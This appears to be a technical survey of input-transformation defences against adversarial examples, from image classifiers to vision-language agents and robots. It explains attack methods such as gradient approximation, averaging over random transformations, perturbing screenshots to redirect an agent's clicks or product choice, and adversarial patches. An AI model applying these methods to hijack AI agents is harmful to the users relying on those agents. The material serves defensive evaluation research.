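Blur is easy to differentiate, but Guo and colleagues chose transformations that are hard to differentiate, hoping to stop even attackers who knew the transformations. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that such transformations mostly hide adversarial examples instead of removing them. They say a defence has "obfuscated gradients" when its design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, and they describe three ways this happens and an attack that works against each.

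A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Rounding is the simplest cause. Raising a pixel from 0.44 to 0.45 doesn't change its rounded value of 3/7, so the derivative is zero and the attacker learns nothing. The answer uses the fact that most transformations return something close to their input, g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards, but pretends on the way back that it did nothing:

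∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), with z = g(x)

The attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. The pixel's value rises a little with each step until it passes 0.5, where its rounded value jumps to 4/7. Each gradient is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps.

The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation, can use any smooth approximation of g in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues needed this for thermometer encoding, which turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000. They replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The forward pass must still use the real transformation. When they used an approximation in both passes, some attacks became many times less effective and others failed completely.

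Random transformations cause a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random crop may be useless for the next. The attacker can average over k random draws t₁, …, t_k:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)))

Expectation over transformation averages the gradients from k random draws of the transformation. The random errors partly cancel, so the error in the average is about √k times smaller than in a single gradient.

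Gradients can also vanish or explode when g runs a long loop, as Defense-GAN does in its search for a matching image. Over 200 steps, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at each step leaves less than a billionth of it, while multiplying by 1.1 makes it almost 200 million times larger. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by changing variables, writing the picture as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs g leaves unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can adjust z using the gradient of L(f(h(z))).

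### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six completely and one partly. The table shows the four defences that clean or rearrange the image, with adversarial training for comparison. Accuracies are percentages, and budgets use a pixel scale of 0 to 1, on which 0.031 is about 8 out of 255.

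| Defence | Pictures | Budget | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, total variation, quilting (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.005, root mean square | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 0.005, root mean square | 92–99 | 55 |
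| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 46 | 47 |

Athalye and colleagues used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered for their defences, a perturbation with about 1% of the image's L2 norm. Athalye's paper also gives the budget once as 0.05 per pixel, but that can't be right, since pixel values go no higher than 1 and 1% is therefore at most 0.01 per pixel. The attacks beat cropping by averaging gradients, and beat rounding and JPEG compression by treating them as the identity when computing gradients. Total variation minimisation and quilting required both methods together. Athalye and colleagues add that the defence may do better if the attacker lacks full details of the quilting.

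Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced random resizing in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. The method scales a 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations. They argued that iterative attacks are fragile. Even with four possible positions, one pixel apart, a perturbation tuned to one position often failed in another. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second in the 2017 contest that Liao and colleagues won, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

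Xie and colleagues tried an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues avoided going through all 12,500 combinations by drawing a fresh random sample at every step, which also kept the perturbation from overfitting to a few of them. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

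*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked PixelDefend by treating its pixel-by-pixel reconstruction as the identity function in the backward pass. The paper also found that placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network added no robustness.

### Why Defense-GAN did better

Defense-GAN replaces a digit with the closest one that its generator G can produce. Athalye and colleagues first asked whether such digits can themselves be adversarial. They changed variables and searched for a z that minimises

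‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

where the second term is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The search always succeeded, and the perturbations were only about 1.4 times as large as those needed without a defence. The generator can therefore draw digits that look right and fool the classifier. A perfect search would return such a digit unchanged, and the defence would have 0% accuracy.

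In practice, the search tends to land near the adversarial digit rather than on it, and that small difference is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues instead treated the search as the identity function, and the resulting attack succeeded 45% of the time.

The remaining 55% accuracy comes from errors in Defense-GAN's search, so it doesn't support the idea behind the defense, that restricting the classifier to natural-looking digits protects it. A better attack on that search might lower the accuracy further. The result also covers only digits, because Defense-GAN was not accurate enough on CIFAR-10 to test there.

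### Attacking without the defender's weights

MagNet relied on keeping its autoencoders' weights secret. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner got around this by training 32 autoencoders of their own. They looked for perturbations that fooled the classifier behind all 32 and passed detectors with a stricter threshold than MagNet's. These perturbations worked on the real MagNet 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. They had to be 37% longer on digits and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 than without a defence, but were still small.

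The same paper shows that a learned cleaner can move attacked pictures even further from the originals. APE-GAN uses a generative network to turn attacked pictures back into clean ones. When the attack was computed through APE-GAN, the attacked pictures were on average 4.3 away from the originals, and the "cleaned" ones were 5.8 away.

### A barrage of random transformations

One reply to these results is that the defences weren't random enough. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests gave this some support. They considered nine of the ten detectors they tested completely broken. The exception randomly switched off parts of the network, which is not an input transformation. They still fooled it 98% of the time by averaging the loss over many random draws, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times as long.

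In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the barrage of random transforms, or BaRT. BaRT draws from a pool of 25 to 30 operations, depending on how one counts them, including noise, blur, colour changes, compression and cropping. It applies several in random order and at random strength. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. They tested it with an attack that averaged over random draws and replaced operations that lacked a usable gradient with small neural networks trained to imitate them.

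In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and varied only the gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Gradient in the attack | All operations | Differentiable operations only |
|---|---|---|
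| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, otherwise imitation | 25.2 | 26.1 |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than assuming that the operations did nothing. This is partly because each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks can't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. Errors also multiply along the chain, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole gradient.

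Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind that they could, with 33 differentiable operations and automatically tuned settings. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under an attack that averaged gradients in the standard way, 85.5% under AutoAttack, and 6.3% under their own attack.

That attack mainly makes the gradients less noisy. It averages the network's raw class scores over the random draws before computing the loss, which is simply the highest wrong score minus the true class's score. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it smooths the direction of movement over many steps. Without this smoothing, accuracy was still 51%. Reducing noise matters because, under standard assumptions, the error of a noisy search after T steps shrinks like 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the noise.

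The widely quoted fall in accuracy from 70% to 6% was therefore measured on this tuned defence, not BaRT itself, whose lowest accuracy in the same paper was 25%. *DRIFT* (2025) later reported accuracy close to zero for both BaRT and JPEG on four networks, at a perturbation budget of 4.

On CIFAR-10, the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the new attack at a budget of 8, while an undefended network kept 0%. Randomness did help there, but adversarial training reached 45–47% at about the same clean accuracy.

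### Training the model to tolerate the randomness

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general case against random transformations. It first shows that most of them have too little randomness to make attacks much harder. The standard attack on random resizing used 30,000 gradient computations, averaging 30 at each of 1,000 steps. Gao and colleagues got the same 100% success with 200 steps and one gradient per step, because many small steps in slightly different random directions already average out the randomness. Averaging at each step helped only against heavy noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it raised the success of a targeted attack from 34.8% to 40.3% for the same total number of gradients.

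Gao and colleagues' second argument starts from heavier randomness, which also confuses the classifier. The defender therefore trains the classifier on transformed pictures until its accuracy recovers. If training succeeds perfectly, so that F(t(x)) = F(x) for every picture x and every random draw t, the transformation no longer changes any answer, and the defended system makes exactly the same mistakes as the undefended one. They conclude that such defences lose robustness as the model becomes invariant to the transformation.

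They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class centres on +1 and the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. Training moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. Their formulas give these percentages for a budget of 0.5 and a random number with a standard deviation of 1:

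| Classifier | Right before the attack | Right before and after | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84 | 69 | 82 |
| Random shift, no training | 71 | 61 | 86 |
| Random shift, trained | 76 | 64 | 84 |
| Trained, with majority vote | 84 | 69 | 82 |

Over all inputs, the undefended classifier scores higher than both single-draw versions of the defence, and training helps. Gao and colleagues instead measure robustness by the last column, which leaves out every input that the random shift already made the classifier get wrong. By that measure, the untrained defence looks best and training lowers the score. The example is good evidence that the random shift never protected anything, but not that training removed protection.

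Their experiments are more convincing. They applied up to six BaRT operations to Imagenette pictures, before and after training the network on transformed pictures. Training raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. This rate also excludes pictures the network misclassified before the attack, but because the attack fools nearly all the rest, accuracy is close to zero whether or not those pictures are counted.

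Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is a partial counterexample, because they had trained the network on transformed pictures and it still kept 29.9% accuracy under attack. But its clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network, so it had not fully learned to tolerate the transformations. On Imagenette, clean accuracy fell by only 6 points, and almost no robustness remained. Two datasets with different budgets can't establish a rule, but they fit a weaker version of the argument, in which protection lasts only as long as the transformations reduce the model's clean accuracy.

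The argument also has a gap. It requires the model to tolerate the transformation on attacked pictures as well as clean ones, while the defender needs tolerance only on the clean ones. The argument would therefore not apply to a transformation that changed the model's answers only on attacked pictures. Gao and colleagues name this as a goal for future defences. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post on the same work, they write that they found no evidence of such defences working against fully informed attackers. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which adds noise to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change an answer.

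### Signs of a misleading evaluation

Extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker, and Athalye and colleagues use this to spot faulty tests. If perturbations computed on another network work better than those computed on the defended system, the defended system's gradients are probably unreliable. For example, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its designers' informed attack but only 67% against transferred perturbations. The corrected attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than with adversarial training alone.

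The gradients are also suspect if an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. The original informed attack on the strongest version of Defense-GAN had no limit and succeeded less than 5% of the time. Another warning sign is if 100,000 random guesses within the size limit include an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed.

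Another warning sign is a single-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative one, but only if the attacker knows about the transformation. The attackers in the filter experiments of Xu and Kurakin did not know about it.

Many defenders argue that an attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues reply that a defence is no more robust if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one. The argument persists in *MOAT* (2026), which protects image networks from attacks that waste their computing time. The defence relies on random resizing and rounding to make informed attacks slow and unreliable.

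*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of operation in a similar setting. A small network on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the picture to a larger one in the cloud, and the attacker tries to overload the cloud by making the small network unsure. The attack raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Of twelve filter settings, JPEG at quality 50 worked best against an attacker unaware of the filter, but 85.6% of pictures still went to the cloud. When the attacker knew the filter, at least 99.8% did in every setting. However, the attacker's budget of 8 was generous, since 0.5 was enough without a filter, so the test can't show whether the filters forced the attacker to make larger changes.

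Tests of random defences can also overstate an attack's success. If a system averages over random draws, an image may fool it on a few draws but not on average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that evaluations typically use 10 to 30 draws, and argues that they should use enough to estimate the average accurately before counting an attack as successful. This matters only where the randomness strengthens the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a later round of attacks on published defences, concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps.

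### Attackers who do not know the transformation

Even simple filters can still be very effective against an attacker who does not know about them. In *MissClick*, the attacker alters a screenshot so that a model clicks on a chosen spot. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a light blur cut the attack's success rate to below 5% on both models tested. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point on one model and by 3 to 5 points on the other. The paper makes no claim about attackers who know of the filter.

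Filters also hinder attackers who can only submit images and see the resulting labels. These attackers try many small changes, and they waste queries because a filter removes some of those changes before they reach the model. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that the perturbations needed on ImageNet had an average length of 3.6 without preprocessing.

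| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Learned compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |

An attacker who knew about the JPEG compression needed less than half the perturbation that would fool the undefended model. A likely reason is that JPEG's rounding enlarges any change that just crosses a threshold, and an attacker who knows the thresholds can exploit this.

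Keeping a common filter secret gives little protection. The attacker first finds two pictures that differ by the smallest possible step in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. The attacker then guesses a filter and alters both pictures in ways that this filter would erase. If the guess is right, the labels stay the same, and if it is wrong, at least one will probably change. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public model library, this method identified a crop in about 52 queries, JPEG quality in 70 and a typical resizing in 49. An unusual resizing took 632. The attack itself takes thousands of queries per picture, and the attacker has to identify the filter only once.

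Learned compression was the exception, because even attackers who knew about it needed perturbations more than four times as large as they did without it. Some of this increase may be due to a weaker attack, since the attack method assumes that filtering an image twice gives the same result as filtering it once, which is not true of learned compressors.

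## Cleaning images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images or acts on what they show. Image defences carry over to it unchanged, because the perturbation is still in the pixels and the defender can apply a transformation g before the model receives the image. However, the inputs tolerate less distortion, because text in a screenshot or photographed sign must stay legible and a mistake can lead the model to click the wrong button.

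### From pixels to an answer or a click

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Software splits the user's text into tokens and looks up an embedding of the same length for each one. The language model receives both sets of embeddings together and writes its reply token by token.

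Every step from a pixel to the probability of the next token is differentiable. An attacker can therefore choose a reply and make small changes to the pixels that make it more likely, without having to swap tokens as in a gradient attack on a prompt.

*MissClick* applies this to models that operate computers. These models write the position of a click as digits, such as 950 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so changing the first digit by one moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while changing the last digit hardly moves it. The attack therefore weights the digits by 100, 10 and 1. With a perturbation budget of 16, it sent 44.9% of clicks to a chosen target on one model and 62.7% on another, compared with 35.2% and 50.7% when all digits counted equally. In one example, a click meant for the quantity field of a shopping page landed on the checkout button. The attacker needs to make the screenshots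 for the model being attacked, because those made for one of the two models redirected the other's clicks only 3.4% and 8.7% of the time.

### Blur and JPEG in front of screen-reading models

In *MissClick*, light blur and JPEG compression nearly stopped attackers unaware of the filtering from redirecting clicks. They were less effective against attacks that only tried to make the click miss, whose success rate fell from 75% to about 20% on one model and from 73% to between 13% and 17% on the other. Redirecting a click requires the model to output particular digits, which almost any disturbance can change, while any large enough error counts as a miss. The filtering also causes some of the remaining misses, since JPEG compression alone made the first model lose about 6% of its correct clicks.

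*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with attackers who know about the filter, from the paper on PRAC, another attack on computer-using agents. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut PRAC's success rate on the open model Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers optimised through the JPEG step, the rate rose to 53.3%, recovering a bit less than half of the drop.

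### A doctored photograph in a web shop

Earlier tests on agents tried JPEG compression, blur and noise, but not diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model. Lin and colleagues used several of these purifiers to clean the images given to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. In their main task, the agent sees a 960 × 540 pixel page with five product cards and a search box naming a product, and it has to choose the matching card. It chooses correctly on 93% of clean pages. The attacker alters the photo on one wrong card to make the agent pick it. The perturbation budget is 64 on the 0–255 scale, which is plainly visible, but two annotators recognised the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones.

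Websites usually shrink and recompress the photos that sellers upload. Three of the eight attacks are therefore optimised to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, while the other five use coarse patterns. Without a defence, at least one attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages, so the agent's accuracy was at most 28%. Lin and colleagues simulated a website by halving the photo's size, saving it as a JPEG and enlarging it again. The coarse attacks then succeeded on only 2 pages, down from 41, even though coarse patterns often survive blur. The optimised attacks still succeeded on 31 pages, down from 37.

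A filter can always be made to look stronger by letting it do more damage to clean inputs. Lin and colleagues therefore compare each purifier with the settings of JPEG, rounding and random noise whose damage to clean inputs comes closest to the purifier's without exceeding it. The best purifier was a faster version of Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise in the regions where the vision encoder responds most strongly. DC-4 denoises in four steps instead of the original 200, and DC-4+ uses more noise outside those regions. The agent averages its scores over four purified copies of the page before choosing.

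The table shows how much accuracy each defence loses on unattacked pages, in percentage points, and its accuracy under attack, in per cent, both with 95% intervals. We test each defence on each page against the attack that works best against it there.

| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | 40.0 (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3 (1.7 to 16.7) |
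| Random noise, standard deviation 16 | 3.4 (0.3 to 6.8) | 39.6 (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1 (5.0 to 20.0) |
| Diffusion, one noise level everywhere | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.5) | 85.0 (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8 (38.3 to 63.3) |
| DC-4 | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) | 87.5 (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5 (45.0 to 70.0) |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 (1.5 to 9.3) | 89.2 (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8 (70.8 to 90.0) |

Against attackers who don't know the defence, diffusion's advantage is large and seems reliable. The losses of accuracy on clean images are too uncertain to match diffusion exactly with a simple filter, but this hardly matters, because even JPEG at quality 10, which lost 7.5 points on clean images, kept only 68.3% accuracy under attack. On 273 new pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the best simple filter with an equal loss on clean images. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they kept 78.3% and 28.3% against the hardened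 attacks.

The gap was smaller after the photo had passed through the simulated website, which is closer to what a real shop would face. There, DC-4 kept 90.8% on the first model and the best simple filter kept 68.3%. Differences of two or three points are not meaningful in these tests. DC-4 scored 85.0% against the three hardened attacks alone and 87.5% against the worst of all eight. The second score should not be higher, because the eight include those three, so the difference must come from the random draws.

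### How far to trust the figures for informed attackers

The informed attacker starts from the best existing perturbation and runs 60 more steps through the defence. For the diffusion purifiers, the attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step and averages them over two random draws. JPEG lost most of the little accuracy it had kept, and DC-4 lost 30 points. Some of each drop may come from the additional steps, which the unaware attacker didn't run.

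Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a better attack could push them lower. This caution is reasonable, because Lee and Kim used 200 steps and averaged 20 runs when they cut DiffPure's accuracy on small photographs, and Sitawarin and colleagues broke a random defence mainly by making the gradients less noisy. When Lin and colleagues extended their attack to 180 steps with a restart, on 20 pages, the accuracy of the purifier with a single noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, while DC-4's fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. DC-4's small drop is hard to interpret because its starting accuracy was far above the 57.5% it scored over all 60 pages, so the test gives little evidence about the pages where the attack was working. Using eight random draws instead of two made almost no difference.

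The paper gives no such check for DC-4+, which has the most impressive figure, 80.8%. DC-4+ differs from DC-4 only in adding more noise outside the strongly responding regions. This extra noise may really protect the photo, or it may just make the attacker's gradients less reliable. Until someone tests DC-4+ against a stronger attack, the figure is best read as the result of one moderately strong attack.

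### Estimating where and how much to clean

Several recent purifiers try to estimate an attack's location or strength from the input. These estimates did not help in the web shop. Without its map of important regions, DC-4 kept 84.2% against unaware attackers, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each input, kept 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that reduced clean performance equally kept 75.0%.

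SSNI's estimate rose by only about 1% when the photo had one of the coarse perturbations. Lin and colleagues explain that the estimator treats such a pattern as ordinary picture content, so the purifier adds no more noise than it would to a clean photo.

### Small text and the cost of resizing

Lin and colleagues' second task uses TextVQA, a set of questions about photographs that contain text. The diffusion model they used works on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, and DC's official program shrinks every input to that size first. The lost detail mostly goes unnoticed in ordinary image classification, since a dog is still recognizable at that resolution. But a letter 20 pixels tall in a photograph 1,024 pixels high shrinks to 5 pixels, and enlarging the picture afterwards can't restore the strokes that distinguished it from similar letters. In the web shop, a product photo of 176 × 176 pixels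 would shrink to about 47 × 83.

Shrinking the input before purification lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points (29.5 to 42.0) on TextVQA and by 16.5 points on the shop pages. On the second model, the drop on TextVQA was 58.8 points. DC-4 avoids shrinking the image by cutting it into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, purifying each at full resolution and blending them together. It lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6).

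The comparison slightly favours the tiled version, DC-4, because it took a majority vote over 20 purified copies and the shrinking version over 8. Without voting, the average accuracy of single DC-4 copies was 10.8 points below the undefended model's, so resizing is still much the larger problem. Each copy takes 1.41 seconds on an H100, so 20 copies run one after another take about 28 seconds, which is slow for an agent that has to read a new screen after every click.

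Results on TextVQA also show that an attacker doesn't need to know a filter's exact setting. With a perturbation budget of 8, the undefended model kept 22.8% accuracy. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised this to 66.9% against a set of attacks that included one hardened against qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack hardened against qualities down to 10, accuracy with JPEG fell to 57.1%. Accuracy with DC-4 was 87.6% against the enlarged set.

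They also calculated how much of each perturbation JPEG's rounding should undo, by counting the pattern amounts that would round to the same value as in the clean picture. This correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 in the shop, so rounding is only part of the reason that JPEG helps.

### The pixels that decide the answer

Lin and colleagues tested whether a page can be cleaned heavily in the places an attacker would use while leaving the important parts alone. When they blanked the photo of the product the agent was looking for, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the level of guessing among five cards. Blanking another product's photo left accuracy at 93.5%. The agent recognises the right product from its photo rather than by elimination.

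Attacks are most effective in the same small areas. On TextVQA, an attack confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, while an attack on an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images. The attack on the letters had run longer, but with equal running time it still succeeded on half of its images.

Cleaning also does its damage in the regions that attacks target. Purifying only the product photos with DC-4+ reduced clean performance 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else reduced it by 0.8 points, with an interval that includes zero. On TextVQA, purifying only the tiles with text reduced clean performance 1.13 times as much as purifying the full image. When the agent's answer depends on a few strokes, a slight change to those pixels can alter it, whether the change comes from an attacker or the purifier. Leaving the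 background unpurified therefore doesn't reduce the loss, since purifying it did little harm.

The purifier was useful even when it left most of the perturbation in place. After DC-4, the coarse perturbations in the product photo kept a median of 91% of their energy (their summed squared pixel changes), yet the agent usually chose correctly. Similarly, Yuezhang and Wei found that purified pictures can be further from the clean originals than the attacked ones were. Presumably a small part of the perturbation causes most of its effect, and the purifier disturbs that part.

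### DiffCAP

Fu and colleagues designed a purifier called DiffCAP specifically for vision-language models. It adds noise to a picture a little at a time, rather than in an amount fixed in advance, and computes the picture's embedding after each addition. It stops when two successive embeddings are similar enough, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. To set the similarity threshold, Fu and colleagues add noise to pairs of clean and attacked pictures until the similarity scores of the two groups look alike, then use the clean group's average score.

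They support the method with a theorem based on randomised smoothing. Once the noise is strong enough, the attacked picture most often gets the same label as the clean one would under that noise. In simplified form, the condition is

σ ≥ 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the picture, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. With noise added, the clean picture must get the right label with probability at least p₁ and each other label with probability at most p₂. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

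The condition is hard to meet in practice. In a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every colour value by 8 on the 0–255 scale produces a perturbation of length about 12 when values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, σ would have to be about 9.5, more than nine times the range from black to white. No model could recognise a picture under that much noise, so the assumption about p₁ would fail. The theorem therefore motivates adding noise but gives no guarantee at realistic perturbation budgets. The stopping rule has a related weakness, because successive embeddings become similar as noise overwhelms the picture, whether or not the attack still works.

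In Fu and colleagues' own tests on six datasets and three models, DiffCAP beat existing defences at captioning and question answering. Lin and colleagues first reproduced its published accuracy to within a point on two image collections. They then tested it on TextVQA, where it did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean images. Under the small perturbations, its accuracy was 60.6%, well above the 22.8% without a defence but far below DC-4's accuracy.

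In the web shop, DiffCAP's accuracy was 30.0% (18.3 to 41.7) against unaware attackers, hardly better than with no defence. On a subset of 20 pages, it was 25.0% against unaware attackers and 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) against informed ones. Five versions with different encoders and thresholds scored between 28.3% and 35.0% against unaware attackers. The most likely explanation is that DiffCAP stops adding noise too early. A purifier with a fixed, very light noise level scored similarly, at 33.3%, and light noise would also explain why DiffCAP does so little harm to clean pictures.

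### CoDefend

In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a purifier on pairs of attacked and clean images. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions, and trained it to follow an instruction to remove adversarial noise while preserving detail. A second component, a fine-tuned language model, adds a protective phrase before the user's question.

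CoDefend and DiffPure both reduced the success rate of attacks that aimed for a particular caption from between 74% and 100% to zero. As with the redirected clicks, preventing the attacker's chosen output is evidently much easier than restoring the right answer. In one of these tests, the model BLIP-2 answered 35.5% of questions correctly under attack. DiffPure raised this to 41.9% and CoDefend to 54.8%. The percentages imply only 31 test pictures for that attack, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

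Zhu and colleagues also trained the system on one type of attack and tested it on three others. Purification alone still beat DiffPure in most cases. The protective phrase was less reliable, and for the model BLIP it lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points on all three unfamiliar attacks. On clean pictures, CoDefend reduced a standard score for caption quality by 4% to 6%, compared with 10% to 17% for DiffPure. DiffPure ran with its usual ImageNet settings, so part of that gap may come from the resolution mismatch that Lin and colleagues measured. None of the tests used an attacker who knew about the defence.

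### Robots and simulated controllers

A camera-guided controller processes a stream of images, so an error in one frame can affect what it does in later ones. In the *ARB4WM* benchmark, JPEG compression and median filtering helped mainly against attackers who didn't know about the filter, and random noise sometimes made performance worse. Without any filter, the most robust controller scored 0.58 when the attacker altered every frame and 0.94 when the attacker altered only every fourth frame (1 is a perfect score). A filter that neutralised the attack on most frames might therefore be enough, though the benchmark did not test this directly. Attacks on the first half of a run did more harm than attacks on the second half, because the early errors stayed in the controller's memory.

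Robots that follow written instructions increasingly use vision-language models that output movements. *DRIFT* (2026, unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name) attacks one such model with a patch covering about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera. In simulation, the robot failed at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. In a sample of five runs, the gripper closed almost immediately, long before the arm reached anything.

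*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to make patches that look like ordinary objects, and reports that they stay effective under common input transformations. Such a patch is coarse, like the stickers on road signs that survived blur, and a purifier that pulls pictures towards natural images may change it little. In one version of the attack, the attacker only submits pictures and observes the robot's movements. With these patches, 86.0% of simulated runs failed, compared with 39.5% when a harmless patch was in view. This attacker wouldn't need to know about a filter, because if one is running while they submit pictures, each patch they try is already tested against it.

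## From pixels to text: transforming characters, tokens and embeddings

Image transformations rely on pictures changing gradually. Averaging two neighbouring pixels gives a colour between them, and a small error in brightness does little harm. A defender can't blur a sentence in the same way and expect it to keep its meaning. No word lies halfway between "bad" and "bold", and one changed word can reverse an instruction, as when "do not delete the file" loses its "not".

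The attacker's limits also differ. A spammer trying to fool a text classifier still needs people to understand the message, so attacks on classifiers mostly swap synonyms or add typos. An attacker who adds a suffix to a chat prompt doesn't need it to be readable, but Jain and colleagues point out that a longer suffix is not automatically better. On images, raising the limit on how much each pixel can change never hurts the attacker, because smaller perturbations remain available and the search takes the same amount of computation. On text, every extra token multiplies the number of combinations, so a search with a fixed amount of computation may end up with a worse suffix.

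The table pairs each image transformation with its nearest text counterpart.

| Image transformation | Nearest text counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding pixel values | Normalising characters, correcting spelling, giving similar words one code | Neighbouring shades look alike, but words with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings |
| Random resizing and cropping | Cutting the text into different tokens | The text itself doesn't change, but the model has rarely seen it cut that way |
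| Blur and random noise | Noise on the vectors that stand for tokens | A blurred pixel is still a colour, but a shifted vector may stand for no token |
| Keeping the main directions of variation | Removing the main direction from the token vectors | The text method discards what the image method keeps |
| Diffusion purification | Denoising a classifier's internal vectors | The denoiser works inside the model, after it has read the text |
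| Rebuilding the picture with an autoencoder | Paraphrasing with another language model | The paraphraser also reads the attacker's words and may act on them |
| Averaging over random copies | Voting over altered prompts | Class probabilities have an average, but written answers don't |

### Characters and spelling

The simplest text transformation replaces unusual characters with ordinary ones. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters that look alike or are invisible. An attacker can write "free" in the wide letters meant for Japanese typesetting, or put a zero-width space inside it, and a filter that searches for "free" will miss it. Unicode's compatibility normalisation turns the wide letters into plain ones. It doesn't remove the zero-width space or convert a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter that looks the same, so the defender needs extra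 rules for those. Like rounding, normalisation maps many inputs onto one and sometimes erases a difference that mattered, as when it turns 10² into 102.

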